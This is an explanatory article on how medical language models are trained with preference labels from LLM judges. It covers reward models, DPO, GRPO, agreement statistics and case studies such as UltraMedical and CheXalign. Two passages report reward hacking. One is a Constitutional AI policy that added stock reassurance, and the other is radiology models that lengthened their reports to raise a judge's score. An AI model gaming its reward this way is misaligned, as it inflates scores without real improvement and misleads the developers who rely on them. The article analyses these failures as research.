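# Reward modelling from synthetic preferences and LLM judges in healthcare

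## Preference labels, reward models and measures of agreement

Reward modelling is the part of language-model training that converts judgements of a model's answers into scores. Developers then adjust the model, called the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the early years of the method, people supplied the judgements. Since 2023, developers of medical language models have increasingly taken them from other language models, which rank candidate answers to a health question or check them against a list of criteria. A large language model (LLM) used in this way is called an LLM judge. A pair of answers is a synthetic preference if a model or a program produced the label or at least one of the answers.

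A short program can mark a multiple-choice licensing exam against its answer key, but a reply to a parent who writes that her infant has had a fever since last night has no such key. Good replies vary in length, order and what they ask the parent, and a bad reply may differ from a good one only by a missing sentence about when to go to hospital. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that the ground truth in such tasks is often a spread of preferences rather than a single correct output, so the reward usually has to come from a learned model or some outside checker.

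Clinicians can do the checking, but their time is expensive. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that one preference label cost $0.67 from a commercial annotation service and $0.06 from GPT-4, at that year's prices. The estimate excluded the extra cost of experts. If a physician earns $120 an hour and needs five minutes to compare two answers, the label costs $10, about 170 times the GPT-4 price. Lee and colleagues also urged extreme caution with model-made labels in medicine, where they held that trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

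### From a preference pair to a training signal

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a question, two answers and a label showing which answer is better. The format became popular partly because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The label records only which answer is better, while training needs a numerical value.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies one. It assumes that every answer *y* to a question *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

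$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1.0 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2.0 gives 88%, and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores affect its preference probabilities. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The scale therefore has no zero point, and no score on it means "safe". When two replies to the same question are both dangerous, one is still preferred and gets the higher score.

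A reward model learns to estimate these scores. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of an answer and outputs one number. Training then goes through the pairs and minimises the following loss, where *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.0 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer 1.0 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is stronger. Raters can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers per prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. Because these pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted when they were scattered through the data, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from each prompt in a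 single batch.

This loss gives a pair in which one answer recommends ten times the correct dose the same weight as a pair in which one answer is slightly clumsy. This weakness matters more in medicine than in chat. Lambert describes a possible fix, a margin term that requires a wider score gap when raters saw a bigger difference in quality. Meta used it for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns at larger scale. Most developers use only which answer raters preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it.

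With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, a frozen copy of it from before training, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the policy's output differs too much from that text.

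The same paper introduced a way to skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the policy:

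$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term *Z*(*x*) is practically impossible to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

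Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5. The implied score gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which again corresponds to a 73% preference probability. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without that weighting.

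DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, such as the medical sets that language models labelled in 2023 and 2024. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses answers that the policy generates during training. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, which serves as a baseline, from each score and divides the result by the group's spread. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, with a cap on how much any one update can gain by shifting an answer's probability. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, estimates the baseline with a second network, the critic. GRPO does not need a critic, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*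 (2024).

With this normalisation, a group of answers that all get the same score provides no training signal apart from the KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for problems that all or none of the samples solve. Small differences in score are more worrying if the scorer is noisy. Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 produce exactly the same update weights as four answers with 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72. A difference of 0.01, which may be due to chance in the scoring, then affects training as much as a real difference in quality.

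GRPO also needs many scores during training. A run that draws eight answers to each of 10,000 questions needs 80,000 scores. No panel of clinicians could score answers that fast, but an LLM judge can. A judge whose scores serve as the reward during training is called a training judge (some papers use the word "verifier").

### Three forms of model judgement

A judge can deliver its verdict as a comparison, as a grade, or as a set of ticks against a checklist.

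Pairwise comparison copies the human labelling task. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its judgement briefly, and then output A, B or a tie. The model may not follow the instruction to ignore order. Lee and colleagues found that their labelling models, especially the smaller ones, favoured answers by position, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, and trained the reward model to reproduce those proportions.

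When grading, the judge sees one answer at a time. Lee and colleagues asked a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. They used this score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without a reward model. This avoids a problem they call staleness, in which the policy's answers drift during training away from the earlier answers that the reward model learned from. In their summarisation test, people preferred the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length) over one trained with a reward model. The same small model was the labeller in both cases.

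A judge can check an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question or for a type of question. The judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. For the parent with the feverish infant, a presence criterion might require the reply to name the signs that call for emergency care, and an absence criterion might require that it not recommend aspirin. A program then combines the decisions into a reward, and the medical systems of 2025 and 2026 use different formulas to do so.

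*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by mechanism, separating models with a scoring layer, models that write out their judgement, and the implicit reward inside DPO. The two classifications are easy to mix up because a pairwise judgement from an LLM judge often becomes training data for a model with a scoring layer, and readers can't tell from the final score how the judge worked.

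### The origin of AI feedback

The practice of training on a model's judgements dates from December 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described training an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The researchers first had a model criticise and revise its own replies to hostile prompts, and fine-tuned on the revisions. The next step, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), gave the field its name. A feedback model read a conversation, two candidate replies and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and chose the reply that fitted the principle better. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and optimised the policy against it.

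Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the team had to clamp them to between 40% and 60% to stop the policy from learning extreme responses. With too much training, the policy became harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The first RLAIF paper therefore already showed reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

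Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness, so they could not tell whether model labels could replace human ones entirely. Lee and colleagues at Google tested this directly by training one policy on human preferences and another on preferences from the company's PaLM 2 model. They then asked people to compare both policies with a baseline trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

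| Human evaluation | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred over the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred over the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two policies directly, they showed no significant preference for either on summaries or helpful dialogue. This is a strong result for cheap labels, but both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates fell to 59% and 61%, so length had accounted for more than half of their advantage over an even split. The tasks also required no expert knowledge. The summaries were of Reddit posts, which any careful reader can check against the original, whereas checking a claim about a drug interaction takes knowledge that most readers lack.

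The paper also shows that a judge's agreement with human labels depends on its prompt and model size. On summaries, the largest version of PaLM 2 matched the human label 78.0% of the time with the best prompt, and 69.8% when the prompt included eight worked examples. The smallest version matched it 62.7% of the time. Better labels also seemed to produce a better policy. When a change of prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries over the other policy's 59% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Lee and colleagues say that this single comparison between two policies is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that the scorer with the highest agreement will train the best model.

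### Measuring agreement with clinicians

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review unrelated to Lambert's book of the same main title, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. How well this works depends on how closely the model's probability matches the human's and how its bias affects the policy trained on it. Medical papers measure this closeness with four statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same judge.

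The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. The percentages for PaLM 2 above are raw agreement. The weakness of raw agreement is that two raters who ignore the answers will still agree quite often, particularly if one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose an LLM judge and a clinician each label the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each labels 90 as acceptable. They agree that 82 answers are acceptable and 2 are unacceptable.

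| | Clinician: acceptable | Clinician: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: acceptable** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Judge: unacceptable** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement between the judge and the clinician is 84%, but the judge passed eight of the ten answers that the clinician rejected. It also rejected eight that the clinician would have passed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p_o* with the agreement *p_e* that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label:

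$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two raters each label answers "acceptable" at random 90% of the time, they will both choose "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. With observed agreement of 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge therefore does barely better than random labelling at the same 90% rate.

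In preference pairs, by contrast, the better answer is about as likely to come first as second. If both raters choose the first answer half the time, chance agreement is only 50%, and PaLM 2's 78% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.56. A judge with 78% agreement can therefore be far better than one with 84%. Kappa is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on how common each label is. The same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68 if half the answers were unacceptable, so a low kappa may partly reflect a test set with very few bad answers.

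Raw agreement and plain kappa treat labels as categories. When raters give numbers, such as quality from 1 to 10, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has two common versions, and researchers do not always state which one they used. Suppose a clinician scores three answers 2, 4 and 6, and a judge scores them 4, 6 and 8. The consistency version ignores the constant offset and gives 1.0, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error and gives 0.67. The offset is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group average, but it would be a serious fault under a rule that releases any answer scoring above 7.

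Macro F1 measures how well the judge identifies each class, treating the clinician's labels as correct. For each class, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the judge finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the class F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the example, precision and recall are both 82/90 for "acceptable", which gives an F1 of 0.91, and both 2/10 for "unacceptable", which gives 0.20. Macro F1 is therefore 0.56. A hospital would probably care most about the 0.20, which the average partly hides.

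All four statistics need a human baseline, since clinicians also disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues compared their 78% with an earlier estimate that human annotators of the same summaries agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. However, they measured the model only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, which are likely to be easier. A judge's agreement with a clinician is most informative when compared with a second clinician's agreement with the first on the same answers.

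## Language models label medical preference data, 2023–2024

Developers built the first synthetic medical preference sets in 2023 and 2024, using three methods. Some sampled several answers to a question and had a language model rank them. Others had a model insert errors into a good text or repair a poor one. In radiology, where public datasets pair each image with a radiologist's report, researchers scored sampled reports by how closely they matched the radiologist's. Newer models have long since replaced the labellers of those years, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores below are out of date. The methods are still in use, and two papers from August 2026 try to fix faults in the radiology version.

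### HuatuoGPT

HuatuoGPT, a Chinese-language model for online medical consultation, appeared in May 2023. In *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticised ChatGPT for refusing to diagnose and never asking the patient questions, though its answers were long and well organised. When told of a stomach ache, ChatGPT listed possible causes and remedies, whereas a doctor asked where the pain was, how long it had lasted and what the patient had eaten the night before. Doctors' messages, however, were short and sometimes incoherent.

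To combine the strengths of ChatGPT's and doctors' answers, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 examples from ChatGPT and 96,000 from doctors. They then sampled several answers to each question from the fine-tuned model and used a language model such as ChatGPT to score them for informativeness, coherence, human preferences and factual accuracy, with the real doctor's diagnosis as a reference. The team used these scores to form the pairs for training a reward model. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 from the reward and updated only the last two layers of the network.

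Including the diagnosis made labelling easier because the scorer could compare an answer with the doctor's conclusion instead of reaching its own. But the scorer combined four qualities into one number, so the reward model's training pairs do not record whether the losing answer had the wrong diagnosis or only lacked detail.

Zhang and colleagues describe no check of ChatGPT's scores by clinicians. Physicians compared the finished models without knowing which had written each answer. They preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT on 52% of 100 single questions and in 58% of 50 longer consultations. At those sample sizes, neither result is clearly different from an even split. Against GPT-4, HuatuoGPT lost 89.5% of the single questions. The best evidence that the AI feedback had an effect is a comparison with a version trained without it. Zhang and colleagues observed in sample answers that only the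 full model asked patients follow-up questions, but they give no rate.

Two other Chinese projects from the same summer used human labellers. *IvyGPT* (2023) describes almost the same reward-model recipe, including the four qualities and the doctors' diagnoses, except that humans gave the scores. *Zhongjing* (2023) trained its reward model on 20,000 sentences that six annotators had ranked. Its team started from a medical base model because they thought that a model already tuned for chat might interfere with the scoring. The HuatuoGPT team instead used their chat-tuned model, hoping it would generalise better. The three projects also differ in their base models and data, so comparing them cannot show what was lost when ChatGPT replaced people.

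### UltraMedical

A year later, in *UltraMedical*, a group led from Tsinghua University (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applied the ranking method on a far larger scale. They assembled 410,000 medical instructions, about 100,000 of which received preference labels. The whole effort, including writing new questions, generating answers and labelling them, cost roughly $20,000, mostly in GPT-4 fees. At the $10 per physician comparison calculated earlier, one label for each of those 100,000 questions would have cost $1 million.

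About half of the instructions were exam questions. Some came from the United States licensing exam and Indian entrance exams, and GPT-4 wrote others by making existing questions harder or by drawing on textbooks. Another fifth asked about the abstracts of research papers. The rest were open-ended and included questions patients had asked doctors online and tasks GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia topics. The team had GPT-3.5 rate the difficulty of questions from 1 to 10 and used the ratings to filter the public datasets, which cut the Indian exam set from 183,000 questions to 59,000. For preference labelling, they took the highest-rated instructions from each source. The rating prompt told GPT-3.5 to treat technical terminology as a sign of difficulty, so this selection probably favored technical questions over the plainly worded messages that patients send.

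Eight models then answered each question: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3, two of Mixtral, Qwen1.5-72B and the team's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. A newer version of GPT-4 received the question, a reference answer where one existed, and all eight models' answers in a single prompt. It scored each model's answer from 1 to 5, explained the score, and then ranked the eight answers. The paper does not mention reordering the answers to cancel out position effects.

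The wording of the scale largely determined what the labels could measure. It mixed accuracy with tone, and no level mentioned harm to a patient. A score of 1 was for answers that were incomplete, vague, off-topic or controversial. A 3 was for an answer that covered all the basic queries but read like a health blog. A 5 was for an answer that "perfectly represents an AI Assistant in biomedicine", which required scientific accuracy and impeccable writing, among other things. To separate candidates with equal scores, GPT-4 was to consider clarity of logic, richness of information and naturalness of language.

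Eight answers per question make 28 possible pairs, so 100,000 questions would yield 2.8 million. The team trained the reward model only on the roughly 1.8 million pairs whose answers had different scores, so GPT-4 seems to have given equal scores in about a third of pairs. If GPT-4 gives only whole numbers on the five-point scale, some ties are unavoidable, and at most 25 of the 28 pairs for each question can have different scores.

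Many of the remaining pairs probably reflect small differences in quality. The paper reproduces one about the genetics of a tremor syndrome, in which GPT-4 gave one answer a 5 and the other a 4 because the second could have linked the genetic changes more directly to the symptoms. The usual training loss gives that pair the same weight as a pair scored 5 and 1.

For DPO, which needs one pair per question, the team used the top-ranked answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If several answers tied for first place, GPT-4's answer became the preferred one. The team knew that GPT-4 might favour its own writing, so they chose a newer version as the judge. But the tie rule still pushed the data towards GPT-4's style, even though the judge had ranked the tied answers equally. There was also no minimum score, so the best of eight poor answers still entered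 the data as a preferred answer.

### The reward model and the experts' corrections

The team trained the UltraMedical reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with one pass over the medical pairs and general preference data on chat, safety and reasoning. To test it, the team set aside 1,000 pairs and recruited three experts to judge them, each with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine. The experts could use academic search engines and skip pairs they could not judge. The team kept the 777 pairs on which at least two experts agreed, and dropped the rest because the question was badly formed, too hard, or had no correct answer to choose.

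Experts disagreed with GPT-4 on 163 of the 777 pairs. Raw agreement was 79%, or a kappa of about 0.58 if each rater chose either position half the time. That is similar to PaLM 2's agreement with lay annotators on Reddit summaries. The figure probably overstates GPT-4's agreement with experts, because they saw its scores and explanations next to the answers and the most doubtful pairs had already been removed. However, some of the 163 disagreements may come from differences in instructions rather than medical errors by GPT-4. The experts' guidelines warned that a longer answer is not necessarily better and included harmlessness as a criterion.

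The team sorted the remaining pairs by difficulty and set aside a group of pairs whose two answers had the same length. The table compares the UltraMedical reward model with the strongest general-purpose model they tested. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test pairs | Number | UltraMedical reward model | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (strong model against weaker ones) | 238 | 94.1% | 95.8% |
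| Hard (both answers scored highly) | 196 | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| Equal length | 180 | 77.2% | 70.6% |
| Experts overruled GPT-4 | 163 | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| Unweighted average | 777 | 80.5% | 78.5% |

GPT-4's label disagreed with the experts' on every pair in the last group, so a reward model that copied GPT-4 perfectly would score zero. Yet a reward model whose medical training labels all came from GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 77% of these pairs. General-purpose reward models scored between 69% and 75%. The most likely explanation is that many of GPT-4's wrong labels were random errors, which averaged out over 1.8 million pairs. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for a certain tone.

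Zhang and colleagues next used the reward model to label their policy's own answers. The policy wrote five answers to each of the 100,000 questions, and the reward model scored them. For open-ended questions, the team labelled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For questions with a known answer, they preferred the highest-scoring correct answer and rejected the lowest-scoring incorrect one, so the labels for much of the data depended partly on the answer key. They had the resources for only one round of this process.

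DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter UltraMedical model's average score on nine sets of medical multiple-choice questions only slightly, from 75.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 77.3% with GPT-4's pairs and 77.5% with the model's own relabelled answers. Multiple-choice tests may understate the effect because they don't measure clarity and completeness, which the labels partly reflected. On K-QA, a set of real clinical questions with free-text answers, GPT-4 graded the finished 8-billion-parameter model's answers as more complete than those of Meta's own tuned Llama 3 of the same size (0.72 against 0.60), with less hallucination (0.09 against 0.19). The 70-billion-parameter UltraMedical model also hallucinated less than Meta's, but its answers were less complete. These comparisons with Meta's models reflect all of UltraMedical's training, so they can't isolate the effect of the preference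 labels.

The team also used the reward model to choose among several sampled answers. For the 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned policy, this raised accuracy from 75.9% to 79.5%, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote. For the 70-billion-parameter policy, the majority vote was more accurate, at 86.9% compared with 85.3% for the reward model. The small reward model was useful for a policy of its own size but less useful for a stronger one, at least on questions where a vote was possible.

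### Pairs made by inserting or repairing errors

A ranked pair shows which answer was preferred, but not why. Researchers can control the reason by introducing errors into a trusted text. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT add false or misleading content to reference summaries of hospital notes. Because they knew which summary had been altered, they could label the reference as preferred and the altered copy as rejected without anyone judging the pair.

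The group's fuller study, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested edits in both directions on discharge instructions, the summaries that patients take home from hospital. In one direction, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 made the reference summary worse. In the other, it repaired a summary by GPT-2, a much weaker model, and the repaired version became the preferred one. The researchers argued that edits are a natural form of feedback because clinicians already correct draft text in their daily work, but that privacy rules make real edits hard to collect.

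The prompt let the model damage a summary by omitting information required for accurate diagnosis and treatment, or by adding information from the note that was not required. The model first listed its edits, then applied them. It had to make equal numbers of additions and omissions and could add no more than five extra words. These limits kept the two summaries similar, so that they would differ in little besides the edits.

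An invented pair shows the result for a patient leaving hospital with a new blood thinner:

| Preferred (the reference) | Rejected (after two edits) |
|---|---|
| You had a blood clot in your leg. Take your warfarin every evening. Do not take ibuprofen for pain. Have your blood tested on Friday. | You had a blood clot in your leg. Take your warfarin every evening. Your chest X-ray was normal. Have your blood tested on Friday. |

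The rejected version lacks the warning about ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in someone on warfarin. The added sentence about the X-ray is true but doesn't help the patient. Mishra and colleagues call both edits hallucinations, although neither produced a false statement. Read strictly, the two operations teach a policy about omission and relevance. They do not cover a tenfold dosing error unless the wrong number appears somewhere in the note.

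One doctor and two medical students checked ten samples. They judged whether each listed edit had worked as intended, and which summary they would rather give the patient. The results for GPT-4's edits were:

| Direction | Additions that worked | Omissions that worked | Annotators preferred the summary labelled better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging the reference | 35% | 72% | 93% |
| Repairing GPT-2's summary | 52% | 12% | 27% |

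Damaging a good summary gave reliable labels even though many of the edits failed, because one serious omission is enough to spoil a summary. Having GPT-4 correct GPT-2's summaries mostly gave wrong labels, as annotators preferred the original in almost three-quarters of the judgements. GPT-4 could add missing facts about half the time, but it rarely picked the right thing to remove.

These figures are rough because three annotators judged only ten samples, so 27% is eight judgements out of 30. The annotators' agreement on whether one of GPT-4's damaging edits really was an error was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.13). They agreed much more on which of the two summaries they preferred (kappa 0.73).

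Mishra and colleagues then trained models on 5,000 notes, using either DPO or a second method, SALT. DPO penalises the whole rejected summary, including the many words it shares with the preferred one. They tried SALT because it compares the two summaries word by word and lowers the probability only of words unique to the rejected one. Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each trained model with those of a model given only supervised fine-tuning, looking for errors that could affect treatment after discharge. When the training data included summaries damaged by GPT-4, Llama 2 won 60% of the comparisons after DPO and 74% after SALT, while GPT-2 won 78% after DPO and 72% after SALT.

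GPT-2 also improved when trained on the repaired summaries, winning 72% of comparisons after DPO and 74% after SALT, although the annotators had thought most of the sampled labels were wrong. Llama 2 trained on the same kind of pairs fell well below its fine-tuned baseline. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to a weak model's mistakes were too simple to help a stronger one. The ten samples may also have been unrepresentative of the labels.

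A label made by inserting errors can isolate a single fault, unlike a ranking. Its weakness is that the editing model inserts the errors described in its prompt, which may not be the ones the policy tends to make.

### Scoring reports against a radiologist's report

Judging a chest X-ray report normally requires looking at the image, and good judges of images were scarce in 2024. But public datasets such as MIMIC-CXR pair many X-rays with the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used those reports as reference answers to rank a policy's own mistakes, so the scorer needed only to compare two texts.

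Each preference pair came from four reports that an existing report-writing model generated for the same X-ray. Each report was scored against the radiologist's, and the highest-scoring report was paired with the lowest. X-rays whose four reports all had the same score were dropped, which removed less than 3% of cases. This process was applied to 80,000 X-rays with one model and 148,000 with a newer one. The two scorers tested were GREEN, a language-model judge built for radiology, and BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity that takes little compute.

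No radiologist checks the pairs. The method was meant to avoid that expense, and the radiologists contributed only the reports they had written for patient care.

Reward hacking showed up early. Models trained on GREEN's choices tended to score higher on GREEN as their reports got longer, and this held for every training algorithm tested but one. BERTScore showed no such trade-off. The two halves of each pair already differed in average length, by about 6–7% for the first model and 17–19% for the second, and earlier work had shown that DPO amplifies small length biases in its data. Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled version:

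$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{words in candidate} / \text{words in reference},\ 1)}$$

A 60-word report's GREEN score drops from 0.60 to 0.40 if the radiologist's reference report has 40 words. A report shorter than the reference gets no penalty. The formula penalizes all extra words, even those that accurately describe the image.

The method needs no new human labels, and its best configuration set a record for CheXbert scores on MIMIC-CXR. These scores come from a program that checks a report for 14 kinds of finding. Performance on six other X-ray tasks held up on average. Even BERTScore, which has no medical knowledge built in, gave labels good enough to improve the reports. But like the training labels, CheXbert scores measure agreement with the radiologist's report, so anything missing from that report affects both training and evaluation.

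### Findings that the reference report omits

Radiologists don't describe everything they could. When an intensive care doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the report may not mention that the heart is slightly enlarged. If a model's report does mention it, a scorer that has only the radiologist's report as a reference counts the true finding as an error. This reverses the preference label, so DPO trains the policy to leave the finding out.

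*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing original reports from the CheXpert dataset with practising radiologists' annotations of the same X-rays.

| Finding | Present in the image but missing from the report | Silent reports that hid the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
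| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

This check covered reference texts, not preference pairs, and the counts are small, but it found a kind of error that a larger dataset would not fix. GPT-4's errors in UltraMedical seem to have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out. Omissions all go in the same direction, so training on more data of the same kind reinforces them.

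Their remedy, PU-DPO, borrows from a branch of statistics called positive-unlabelled learning. It treats a finding mentioned in the report as present, and an unmentioned one as unknown. To build a pair, the researchers take a report sampled from the policy and edit it into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that omits it. They then train with a corrected loss:

$$R = \alpha R_p^{+} - \alpha R_p^{-} + R_X^{-}$$

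Here α is the true share of X-rays that show the finding. *R_p⁺* is the average loss on those X-rays for failing to prefer the version that mentions the finding. *R_p⁻* is the average loss on the same X-rays when the version that omits it is treated as correct, and *R_X⁻* is that loss averaged over all X-rays.

If 150 of 1,000 patients have an enlarged heart and the reports mention it for 84 of them, the other 66 are among the 916 patients whose reports don't mention it. Ordinary training would treat all 916 as having healthy hearts and teach the policy to omit the finding for each of them. The third term of the PU-DPO loss treats omission as correct for all 1,000 patients. This is wrong for the 150 who have the condition, so the second term subtracts their contribution, which it estimates by scaling up from the 84 known cases. The first term, scaled up in the same way, rewards mentioning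 the finding. The resulting loss is correct on average, without anyone having to identify the 66 missed patients.

The correction requires knowing α or estimating it well. It also assumes that the reports never mention an absent finding, and that the 84 mentioned cases are a random sample of the 150. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the motivation for the method, since radiologists are more likely to omit a mild enlargement than a severe one. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore apply the correction separately to narrow subtypes, such as "small left-sided pleural effusion", and assume random omission only within each. This accounts for severity and location but not for the reason for the scan. For example, an intensive-care X-ray with tubes in view may have a shorter report whatever the size of the heart.

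They report consistently better detection and recovery of the hidden findings than with standard training, both in semi-synthetic experiments and on two X-ray benchmarks with three base models.

### Wording mixed with findings

Several radiology projects introduced a second fault by using the radiologist's report as the preferred text and the model's report as the rejected one. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* that such pairs differ in phrasing and word order as well as in medical content. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Heart size normal. Small left effusion" and the model wrote "The cardiac silhouette is within normal limits. No pleural effusion is seen." The reports agree about the heart but disagree about the effusion. DPO cannot distinguish a difference in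 wording from a difference in findings, so it pushes the policy towards the radiologist's phrasing in both sentences. Hein and colleagues had largely avoided this problem because the same model wrote both reports in each pair.

Hu and colleagues' method, DPO-Clin, addresses this by rewriting the preferred report. A program extracts the medical terms from both reports, notes whether each report affirms or denies them, and matches them up. It sorts the results into correct matches, findings only the model reported, findings the model missed, and findings on which the reports contradict each other. GPT-4o uses this list to write a new preferred report that gives the radiologist's findings in the model's phrasing. In the example, the new report would differ from the rejected one only on the pleural effusion: "The cardiac silhouette is within normal limits. A small left pleural effusion is seen."

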